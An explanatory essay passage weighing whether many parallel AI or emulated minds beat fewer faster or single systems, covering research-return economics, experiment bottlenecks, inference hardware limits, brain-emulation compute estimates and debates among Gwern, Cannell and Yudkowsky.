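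Bloom and colleagues say that economists have not agreed on a value for L. Their main results use 1, and they check whether 0.75 would change their conclusions. They also mention an economist who considered values above 1, in case researchers make each other more productive. So 0.75 is a plausible assumption that nobody derived from data, and 0.5 has no better basis.

We can estimate only the ratio of L to b from steady progress. If growth in the number of researchers just offsets the growing difficulty of the problems, then L times the growth rate of N equals b times the growth rate of A.

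In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply this relationship to AI research. They assume that each year, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third, while research effort, including computing for experiments, triples. The ratio is therefore 1, which is consistent with L and b both being 1 or both being 0.5.

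These two cases fit the past equally well but lead to very different futures. The table shows what the equation implies if research effort increased 1,000-fold overnight and then stayed constant, and what it implies if everything involved in research became 1,000 times faster.

| Change | L and b | Time to double efficiency | Time to improve it 1,000-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 times the effort | both 1 | 8 hours | 11 months |
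| 1,000 times the effort | both 0.5 | 9 days | 21 months |
| 1,000 times the speed | both 0.5 | 7 hours | 20 days |

These times are not forecasts, since many experiments take longer than eight hours. To separate L from b, economists would need cases where the number of researchers in a field changes suddenly and nothing else does, and such cases are rare.

### Whether more scientists have made more discoveries

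Phil Goetz, another participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, claimed that adding more scientists now accomplishes roughly nothing, which would mean that L is close to zero. Using four lists of significant advances, he calculated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientific journals rose by about as much, and he guessed that the number of scientists did too, so the total number of significant advances would have hardly changed. He offered to email a draft on request but did not post the data.

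Goetz blames the way science is organized. Researchers in a field can read only so many papers, and they mostly read those that others already cite, so good work by most scientists goes unnoticed. But this explanation weakens his evidence, because if only a few results can become famous in each generation, a list of significant advances will stay about the same length however much scientists discover.

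Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One of these commenters had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experimenters put some on a surface, attached a few wires and measured its electrical properties, and this work won a Nobel Prize. The commenter had published one of the simple experiments, which nobody could publish again. Some years later, a publishable experiment required a large, perfect sheet of graphene, separated from a second sheet by a layer of boron nitride, with wires in exact positions.

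The same commenter asked whether science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. Goetz's claim implies that it would, which is very hard to believe. Goetz answered that when problems get too hard, researchers build better tools until the problems are worth working on again, so the returns to research should stay fairly steady. A third participant thought every explanation fit the known facts and nobody had evidence to choose between them. In the equation, crowding lowers L and harder problems raise b, and we can't tell these effects apart from Goetz's lists.

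Bloom and colleagues have much better data, but it has the same limitation. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, while semiconductor companies' research effort rose 18-fold (or between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on which research they count). The same percentage improvement therefore took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, so growth per unit of research has fallen by a factor of 41.

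The share of the 18-fold increase that comes from crowding depends on L. If L is 0.75, 18 times as many researchers make progress only 8.7 times as fast on problems of equal difficulty. Harder problems account for a factor of 8.7, and crowding for the remaining factor of about 2. If L is 0.5, each accounts for a factor of about 4.2. If L were zero, crowding would account for the whole increase.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether steady percentage growth is the right benchmark. On the trend Bloom and colleagues describe, a two-year doubling added about three million times as many transistors to a chip in 2014 as in 1971, so research has become far more productive when measured by transistors added. This choice matters less for comparing many minds with fast ones, because both face the same hard problems. At any given level of technology, b slows both equally, and only a low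 L favors the fast ones.

### The Polymath projects

Mathematics is a useful field for studying the effect of adding researchers, because mathematicians rarely have to wait for laboratory results. In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to work together on a new proof of a known theorem by posting even half-formed ideas as comments. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 comments for the project, which he called Polymath, and Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded. This was quick, but nobody knows how long he would have needed alone.

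A later project shows what kind of mathematical work a group can divide. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 70 million. A Polymath group led by Terence Tao reduced this number to 4,680 within months. Zhang's proof had several stages, and an improvement to any of them lowered the final number, so people could work on different stages at once. Then James Maynard, also working alone, lowered it to 600 with a different method. The group combined his method with its own and lowered the number to 246.

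Another Polymath group began work in 2010 on a problem about sequences posed by Paul Erdős. The group reduced the problem to a more specific question and then got stuck. Tao solved the original problem in 2015, using this reduction and ideas from a new result by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł. More participants in 2010 would not have helped unless they could have found those ideas themselves.

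In both later projects, the group made useful progress but depended on ideas from one or two people outside it. Three projects aren't enough to estimate L, though, and the volunteers could join or leave whenever they liked.

### Waiting for experiments

The thousandfold gain from speed assumed that experiments speed up as well. If they don't, they act as the serial fraction in Amdahl's law. If experiments take half of a project's time, researchers who think 1,000 times faster finish only about twice as fast. A large group that could divide the thinking efficiently would finish nearly as soon, because both would spend almost all their time waiting for experiments.

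Running several experiments at once can give an answer sooner. Suppose engineers want to know the temperature at which a material fails. There are 1,024 possible answers, and testing a sample at one temperature takes a month. If they test one sample at a time, always in the middle of the remaining range, each test rules out half of the remaining possibilities. If they run three tests at once, they can divide the range into four equal parts and rule out three quarters of the possibilities each month.

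| Tests at once | Months | Total tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

The engineers can save nine months by doing about a hundred times as many tests, because they can list every useful test in advance. But if the second experiment needs a molecule that the first one produces, or a tool designed using the first result, they have to wait.

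Running experiments in parallel also doesn't shorten any one of them. Commenters under *Superintelligence 5* mention components that engineers have to run for months to test their reliability, and astronomical events that occur once a decade. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic likewise points out that even a self-improving AI couldn't find out early what a drug does over decades of use. A trial with more patients would reveal rare side effects sooner, but not those that take 20 years to develop.

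Experiments in AI research need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. If a company had 1,000 times as many researchers and the same computing for experiments, each would get a thousandth as much. Researchers who were 1,000 times faster would have the same shortage. Either group could partly compensate by choosing experiments more carefully, but the only attempt they cite to measure how far researchers can substitute for computing was inconclusive.

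Small experiments are cheap, and a company can run many at once, but they may not reveal some improvements. A study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the best ideas work only at large scale, researchers have to test them in large experiments, and they can run fewer of those at once.

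### AI research in 2025 and 2026

Forecasters already allow for such limits. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a fictional AI company runs 200,000 copies of a model, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. The company's algorithms improve only four times as fast as before because, in the scenario, bottlenecks and diminishing returns to programming limit the gain. But the fourfold figure is a judgment about how much to discount parallel labor, so it isn't evidence for a low L.

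The number of AI agents actually doing research is now approaching the same scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. By Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude did not operate without humans in any of the work Anthropic measured.

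Anthropic has also reported finding no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The number of agents shows how much work runs in parallel, but not how much sooner the company gets results. The two findings together aren't enough to determine L, because many of the agents may be doing small tasks that no researcher would have spent time on. Human review of code has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to the news site The Decoder.

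Another way to estimate the effect is to count finished code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day to its software as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, put this figure into several economic models, which all implied that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Even if he is right, the company's overall progress could have less than doubled, because researchers who produce twice as much may have to wait longer for experiments.

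Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without more people or computing. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In their model, the acceleration sustains itself if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude's score had risen by about 16 points since early 2025, so the gain was about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, but that the gain per point is rising.

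The 15% threshold assumes that the ratio of L to b is 1. If the ratio were 0.5, the threshold would be about 31%. In a METR research note (2026), two of the paper's authors call their choice of numbers very loose and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

Their model also includes a conversion rate between better minds and more minds. Based on estimates from 2023, one more point on the index is equivalent to running roughly 16% to 35% more copies. At this rate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.8 would do as much research as about 11 to 120 copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model from early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the rate is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks. The rate also assumes that enough copies of a weaker model can always replace a stronger one, which may be false for problems the weaker model can't solve at all.

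None of this evidence directly compares more researchers with faster ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers at AI companies how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or twice both. If the managers said that doubling both would less than double progress, L would probably be below 1, although they would only be guessing. The companies could also randomly vary how much AI labor and computing for experiments each team gets, and measure the results. Giving some teams faster agents and others more agents would test the difference directly.

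## What the same hardware could run instead

Nobody knows whether a company would gain more from extra AI researchers or from faster ones. But a data center that can run a million simulated researchers could instead run any other program that fits on its hardware.

### The dominance argument

If the ideal single AI is the best program the hardware can run, it can never do worse than the collection of simulated minds, because that collection is also a program the hardware can run.

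The argument is valid, but largely because its definitions are generous. If a single system can consist of separate minds, a data center full of minds would count as the ideal single AI if it turned out to be the best design. If "single" means one stream of thought, the data center doesn't count and the argument fails, because one stream could well do worse than a million on hardware that can't run any stream very fast. A more useful definition of a single AI is one system with a shared memory that can work on separate attempts whenever that is best. Such a system should do about as well as a group even on tasks that suit groups.

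Assuming an "ideal" AI is just as generous. For any task and deadline, some program would do best, but someone would have to find it. Stockfish 17 would have run on 2021 computers and beaten Stockfish 14, released that year, but programmers needed three more years to write it. The argument may therefore compare the simulated minds with a program that nobody will ever find.

It also doesn't specify the size of the gap. It would be true whether the single system did the same amount of work as the simulated minds or a billion times as much. The size of the gap depends partly on whether extra hardware can make one mind faster.

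### Why more hardware doesn't simply mean more speed

In 2002 Intel sold a processor that ran at 3 gigahertz, or three billion cycles a second. Desktop processors now reach about 6 gigahertz in short bursts. Manufacturers have used most of the transistors added since 2002 to do more operations at once.

Heat is the main reason to use more chips instead of faster ones. A chip's power use grows in proportion to its clock rate and to the square of its voltage, and a higher clock rate usually needs a higher voltage. If the voltage had to rise in proportion to the clock rate, a chip running twice as fast would use eight times the power. Two chips at the original rate would do the same number of operations with twice the power.

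A clock cycle is also much shorter than any useful step of a language model. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives figures for the A100, a GPU that runs at 1.41 gigahertz. The A100 needs at least 4.5 microseconds, or about 6,300 cycles, to multiply two matrices (tables of numbers), however small, and around 100 microseconds if it uses most of its capacity. A model with 100 layers needs about 200 multiplications in a row for each token. At 100 microseconds each, they take 20 milliseconds, which allows 50 tokens a second. At 4.5 microseconds each, the limit would be about 1,100 tokens a second, but nearly all of the chip's capacity would go unused.

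These figures are for one stream of text. *How fast can we perform a forward pass* points out that if a model completes a thousand passes in one second by running them in parallel, each pass still takes a second, not a millisecond.

### One stream of text or hundreds

The speed of a single stream usually depends on how fast the chips can read memory, because they have to read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to write each token. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) uses this kind of theoretical limit to judge how close a program comes to the best possible speed.

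Suppose a model has 400 gigabytes of weights and runs on 16 chips that can each read 4.8 terabytes a second. Together they read 76.8 terabytes a second, so reading the weights once takes 5.2 milliseconds and one stream can produce at most 192 tokens a second. Faster arithmetic wouldn't help, because the chips spend most of the time waiting for data.

But once a chip has read a weight, it can use that weight for many streams, which is called batching. Suppose each stream also has 2 gigabytes of stored notes on its own text. The chips have to read these notes too, and can't share them between streams. The table shows the resulting limits if the chips can do the arithmetic while they read.

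| Streams | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 191 | 191 |
| 10 | 183 | 1,830 |
| 100 | 128 | 12,800 |
| 400 | 64 | 25,600 |

A hundred copies can run on the hardware that one copy needs, each at two thirds of the speed. If 99 of them stopped, the remaining one would speed up by only half. (Many current models read only some of their weights for each token. This makes a single stream faster, but streams that need different weights share less.)

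More chips would make a single stream faster, since each would have fewer weights to read, but the chips have to exchange results within every layer. If 100 layers need two exchanges each and an exchange takes 10 microseconds, the exchanges add 2 milliseconds per token. At that rate, 16 chips generate 139 tokens a second, 160 chips generate 397, and 1,600 chips generate 487. Amdahl's law applies again, with the exchanges as the serial part, so no number of chips could exceed 500 tokens a second.

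Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, models the limits on arithmetic, memory, network bandwidth and delay together, then searches for the arrangement of chips and streams that gives the highest speed at each price. The resulting curve shows how much speed a company can gain by paying more per token.

Prices give a rough idea of how much total output is lost by making one stream faster. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced a fast mode for its model Claude Opus 4.6 that wrote up to 2.5 times as fast and cost six times as much per token. At top speed, an hour of one fast stream therefore cost as much as an hour of 15 ordinary streams, which together would write six times as much text. The price includes Anthropic's profit, so the actual loss of output on the hardware may be smaller.

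Other hardware can move the whole curve. Cerebras makes chips the size of a dinner plate that keep a model's weights in very fast on-chip memory. In November 2024 it reported running a Meta model with 405 billion weights at 969 tokens a second.

Guessing ahead can also turn spare parallel capacity into speed. As Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, explains, a small model quickly drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes hardly longer than writing one token. It keeps the draft up to the first disagreement and throws the rest away. If the large model accepts each guess with probability p, a draft of k tokens yields on average

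(1 − pᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − p)

tokens per pass, including one that the large model supplies itself. With four guesses, this is 3.4 tokens if p is 0.8, but only 1.4 if p is 0.3. The method therefore saves time on predictable words and little on the hard ones, where the large model is most likely to disagree.

*LLMs can be faster*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, lists further ways to reduce the delay, including hardware that computes with light. Gwern is interested in them because AIs could be much faster than people even if they never became much more intelligent.

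### How fast a simulated brain could run

Light in glass fiber travels 100 meters in 0.5 microseconds. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, 2,000 times as long. According to Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, the brain's fastest signals also take about a millisecond to cross 10 centimeters.

If a simulation took one step per millisecond of brain time, and each step had to wait for a signal from the far end of a 100-meter building, it could run at most 2,000 times as fast as a brain. Switches and other network equipment might raise the delay to 5 microseconds, which would lower the limit to 200 times. With that delay, a simulation that needed ten steps per millisecond could run at most 20 times as fast.

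A brain running a million times faster would have one nanosecond for each step. Light in fiber travels only 20 centimeters in that time, so the machine would have to be about the size of a head. Cannell estimates that an artificial brain as efficient as ours would use about 10 watts at normal speed, 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. A brain-sized machine using 10 megawatts would be hotter than the surface of the sun. At a thousandfold speed-up, the machine could be up to 200 meters across, which leaves plenty of room for cooling.

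A thousand brains at normal speed would also use 10 kilowatts by this estimate. Running one brain a thousand times faster would therefore use no more energy than running a thousand at normal speed, provided that the parts didn't need a higher voltage to run faster.

These limits are not absolute. Parts of a brain that mostly exchange signals with their neighbors wouldn't have to wait at every step for signals from the far end of the building, and a different kind of mind might need fewer steps to reach the same conclusion.

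### Few fast emulations or many slow ones

In *The Duplicator*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) imagines a machine that instantly copies people and argues that it would make the economy grow explosively. Some of his readers then discussed whether anyone would want many copies if brain emulations became possible.

One reader thought a data center would run only a handful of fast brain emulations. A brain has billions of slow neurons, so many processors should be able to share the work of simulating it. One emulation running 1,000 times faster would then be more useful than 1,000 at normal speed, since each of the 1,000 would have to understand the problem and spend time explaining things to the others. The fast emulations could later find ways to enlarge their own brains and use any leftover hardware.

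Another reader objected that processors become less efficient as they get faster, so running an emulation a thousand times faster would cost far more than a thousand times as much. Only emulations with extremely urgent work would run at top speed. An emulation could also learn about the problem on an expensive fast machine, and its owner could then copy it to many cheap, slow ones.

The first reader answered that more processors would be enough, even if they were no faster. If each computer simulated a small cube of the brain, it would have to exchange signals only with the computers simulating the six neighboring cubes. A million computers might then simulate the brain 500,000 times faster.

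A third reader expected communication to become a problem much sooner. Suppose a computer has ten times the data capacity it needs to simulate a brain at normal speed. Doubling the speed takes two computers, and both need all the data twice as often, so the traffic quadruples. Traffic grows with the square of the speed, so it exceeds the capacity soon after the speed has tripled. The numbers are invented, and this growth rate depends on every computer needing data from the whole brain at each step.

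Dividing the brain into cubes reduces this traffic but doesn't remove the problem. A cube's computation depends on its volume, while the number of signals crossing its faces depends on their area. With 1,000 times as many cubes, each edge is a tenth as long, so communication grows tenfold relative to computation.

The first reader became less confident on hearing that engineers had already built machines with 100 million artificial neurons. The first emulations might run on such hardware, with nearly one processing unit per neuron. In that case, adding more units would not make them much faster.

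The readers disagreed about how many processors can simulate one brain before they spend most of their time waiting, and nobody knows the number because there is no emulation to test. An owner can use extra hardware to make an emulation faster up to that number, but beyond it the hardware is more useful for running other minds or making the same mind larger.

### The case for slow, parallel hardware

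Cannell thinks slow, highly parallel hardware is the efficient choice for intelligence in general. According to him, a single 2021 GPU could do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the speed of a brain, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store it. Storing the network would take about 1,000 GPUs, which could then run 1,000 copies of it.

Batching would let GPUs run many copies of a simulated mind efficiently, as it does with copies of a language model, because the copies could share each read from memory. Running one copy 1,000 times faster would instead require reading all the memory 1,000 times as often. But the copies can share reads only as long as their connections are the same. Minds that learned different things would develop different connections, and each would need to store at least its differences.

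Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* responds to Yudkowsky's claim that general intelligence takes fewer operations per second on hardware that can run a billion of them in sequence than in a brain, which can run only about 100 in sequence. Cannell argues that a chip with 100 billion transistors wastes nearly all of them if it executes one instruction at a time, because it could do tens or even hundreds of thousands of simple multiplications in the same cycle.

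Both can be right, because Yudkowsky counts operations and Cannell counts what the hardware could have done instead. Suppose a chip can do either one operation per cycle in sequence or 100,000 in parallel. A serial method that needs a thousandth as many operations as a parallel one is still 100 times slower. But looking up a name in a sorted list of a billion takes only 30 steps if each step halves the range, while comparing all the names, 100,000 at a time, takes 10,000 steps. In that case the serial method is much faster. Nobody knows how much of thinking resembles such a search.

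Cannell's argument is also about hardware, not the number of minds. A brain has about 86 billion slow neurons, yet it is usually one mind. If slow parallel hardware is best, that counts against a very fast single mind but not against an integrated system that uses all the hardware at once.

The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out in 1982 that quick judgments take few successive steps. People can recognize a face in about half a second, and a neuron needs several milliseconds to respond, so there is time for only about 100 steps in a row. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, each step contains about five trillion operations. A single mind could therefore, in principle, keep a very large number of processors busy.

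Cannell concludes from similar figures for vision that the brain already thinks in nearly the smallest possible number of steps. If so, no AI on equivalent hardware, running at the same clock rate, could think much faster than an artificial brain. This is plausible for recognizing objects, because animals that took too long died. It is less convincing for a proof that takes an hour, time for about 700,000 neural steps, because evolution had little reason to make proofs short.

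The energy estimates are also disputed. Yudkowsky considers the brain about half a million times less efficient than physics allows, while Cannell thinks it is probably within a factor of about ten of the limit, given its size. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* rejects Cannell's analysis. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts large savings from better software, on the view that researchers have yet to discover a fairly simple core of intelligence that needs much less computation than current AI.

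When many minds and one system compete for the same hardware, efficiency determines what each can do with it. A commenter under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, another of Cannell's essays, objects that efficiency hardly matters because a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. That is a good objection if the question is whether AI could surpass humans, but it doesn't address a comparison on the same hardware.

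### How much computation human-like minds waste

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) estimates that simulating a brain in real time would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second if simple models of its neurons were enough, about 10²² if the simulation needed detailed models of the electrical activity inside each neuron, and about 10²⁵ if it also needed the cells' chemistry.

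*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many operations a second would be enough to do what a brain can do, however the program works internally. Carlsmith considered 10¹⁵ more likely than not to be enough, with most of his range between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷.

A data center with a million GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, can do 10²¹ operations a second in total. The table shows how many minds it could run at human speed, ignoring limits on memory and communication.

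| Kind of mind | Operations per second | Minds at human speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emulation with detailed neurons | 10²² | one, at a tenth of human speed |
| Emulation with simple neurons | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 |
| Equally able program, high estimate | 10¹⁷ | 10,000 |
| Equally able program, middle estimate | 10¹⁵ | 1 million |
| Equally able program, low estimate | 10¹³ | 100 million |

Emulating a brain may waste from 90% to nearly all of the computation. The most optimistic emulation would need 1,000 times as much computation as the middle estimate for an equally able program. However, Carlsmith assumed that someone could write that program. Human-level AI instances wouldn't simulate neurons, so the ideal single AI has this advantage mainly over a data center of emulations.

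Even an efficient human-level mind is far too large for many tasks. Cannell points out that the rules of Go are so simple that a brain-sized network would be mostly idle while playing it, and AlphaGo Zero played far above human level with a much smaller one. According to one participant in the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a language model at 50 tokens a second wrote about 20 times as fast as a person typing quickly, whereas computers multiply large numbers at least ten billion times as fast as people do. A mind multiplying numbers by hand wastes nearly all of its computation. How much it would waste on an open research problem is unknown, since such a problem might use most of what a mind can do.

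Simulated minds in a data center can avoid some of this by using ordinary programs as tools. If they use a calculator for arithmetic and Stockfish for chess, they lose only the time it takes to make each request.

### Whether enough ordinary minds can replace a better one

An owner can also use extra hardware to get better answers instead of more or faster ones. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* points out that a company might offer the public a model that uses little computation per answer, while using more computation to get better results for itself or a few customers. The same hardware can therefore run many copies that each use little computation, or fewer, more capable ones.

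AISafety.info expects ten thousand average physicists to fail to come up with general relativity, but how well they do might depend on whether they can recognize partial progress. Suppose the theory requires five separate insights, and each physicist has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching each one. A physicist working alone has a one in 10¹⁵ chance of reaching all five, so ten thousand who never talk will almost certainly fail. If everyone can recognize a real step and continue from it, the chance that at least one of them finds the next insight is 99.995% each time, and the chance of getting all five is 99.98%.

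In 1907 Einstein realized that a person in free fall doesn't feel any weight. By 1912 he was thinking of gravity as curved space and time, and his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him with the mathematics. In 1915 his final equations explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that had puzzled astronomers for decades. Other physicists could check the result for Mercury, but it was much harder to see in 1907 that a thought about falling was the first step toward a theory of gravity. A group of average physicists might have ignored whoever had that thought.

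The calculation also assumes that an average mind has some chance of reaching each of the five insights. If one is beyond average minds, running more such minds won't produce it.

Many minds can more easily make up for a lack of reliability. A mind that errs in 2% of its steps completes 100 steps without an error only 13% of the time, compared with 37% for one that errs in 1%. But if three of the weaker minds vote on every step, and their errors are independent, the error rate falls to 0.12% and they succeed 89% of the time, using three times the computation.

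### Whether complexity limits a better mind's advantage

Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* rejects almost every step of some critics' argument that even a far more intelligent system would have only a small advantage. These critics say that many important problems get so much harder as they get larger that the best mind can solve only slightly larger ones than other minds can, and will therefore achieve only slightly more.

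First, these theorems also usually concern exact answers in the worst case. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard example of a hard problem, yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the best possible one. Also, even if difficulty grows with problem size at the same rate for two minds, one can be thousands of times faster at every size because it has better programs or chips.

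Small advantages can also have large effects, especially when they add up. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak Elo rating of 2,882 with a program's rating of 3,358. The program's expected score is 94% per game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

This argument shows that a better mind could have a decisive advantage, but not that it would have one over a large group. Gwern also lists the ability to make many copies as an advantage of AI, and a data center of minds has that ability too. Gwern concludes that we can learn little from complexity classes about what humans or AIs can do, and that setting limits requires a much more detailed analysis of particular tasks and resources.

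### Simulating or designing a better mind

The crowd passing slips of paper could in principle carry out every step of a better mind's program. Suppose that program needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and each simulated person completes one operation every ten seconds. A million people would then do 100,000 operations a second and need about 317 years to reproduce one second of the better mind's thinking. If the people ran 100 times faster, they would need a little over three years.

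If each person also takes 10¹⁵ operations a second to simulate, the hardware does 10¹⁶ operations for each one a person does by hand. The same hardware could run a million copies of the better mind directly at full speed.

Gwern makes a similar point about an ant that has galaxies of notebooks and billions of years. The ant might eventually understand human civilization, but the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant. Someone would also have to set the ant up to use the notebooks well, just as the people with the slips of paper need someone to give them the better mind's program.

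A group might imitate a better mind less literally by dividing that mind's thinking into small questions, as in Christiano's tree. This avoids the enormous slowdown, but it won't work if the better mind's advantage comes from seeing thousands of details at once.

Designing a better mind is more promising, because the same hardware could then run it. The writer Ramez Naam doubts that this would go far. He argues that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team. That mind would have about 70% of the AI's own intelligence. Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself and keep 100%. Naam also assumes a fixed amount of computation, whereas a successful AI could use more.

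On Naam's assumption, a million teams that divided the work perfectly could design a mind 1,000 times as intelligent as one team. If the difficulty instead doubled with each added unit of intelligence, they would gain only about 20 units. Without a unit of intelligence, we can't tell which assumption is closer to the truth. The teams would also probably not divide the work perfectly, as in other research.

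Whether a group should try also depends on the deadline. If the group needs a time T for its job, and a new system would be q times as fast at it, designing the system pays off when it takes less than

T × (1 − 1/q)

If a job would take the group a year, it could spend up to about 11 months designing a system that works ten times faster and still finish within the year. For a job that takes a day, the group would have less than 22 hours to invent, train and test that system.
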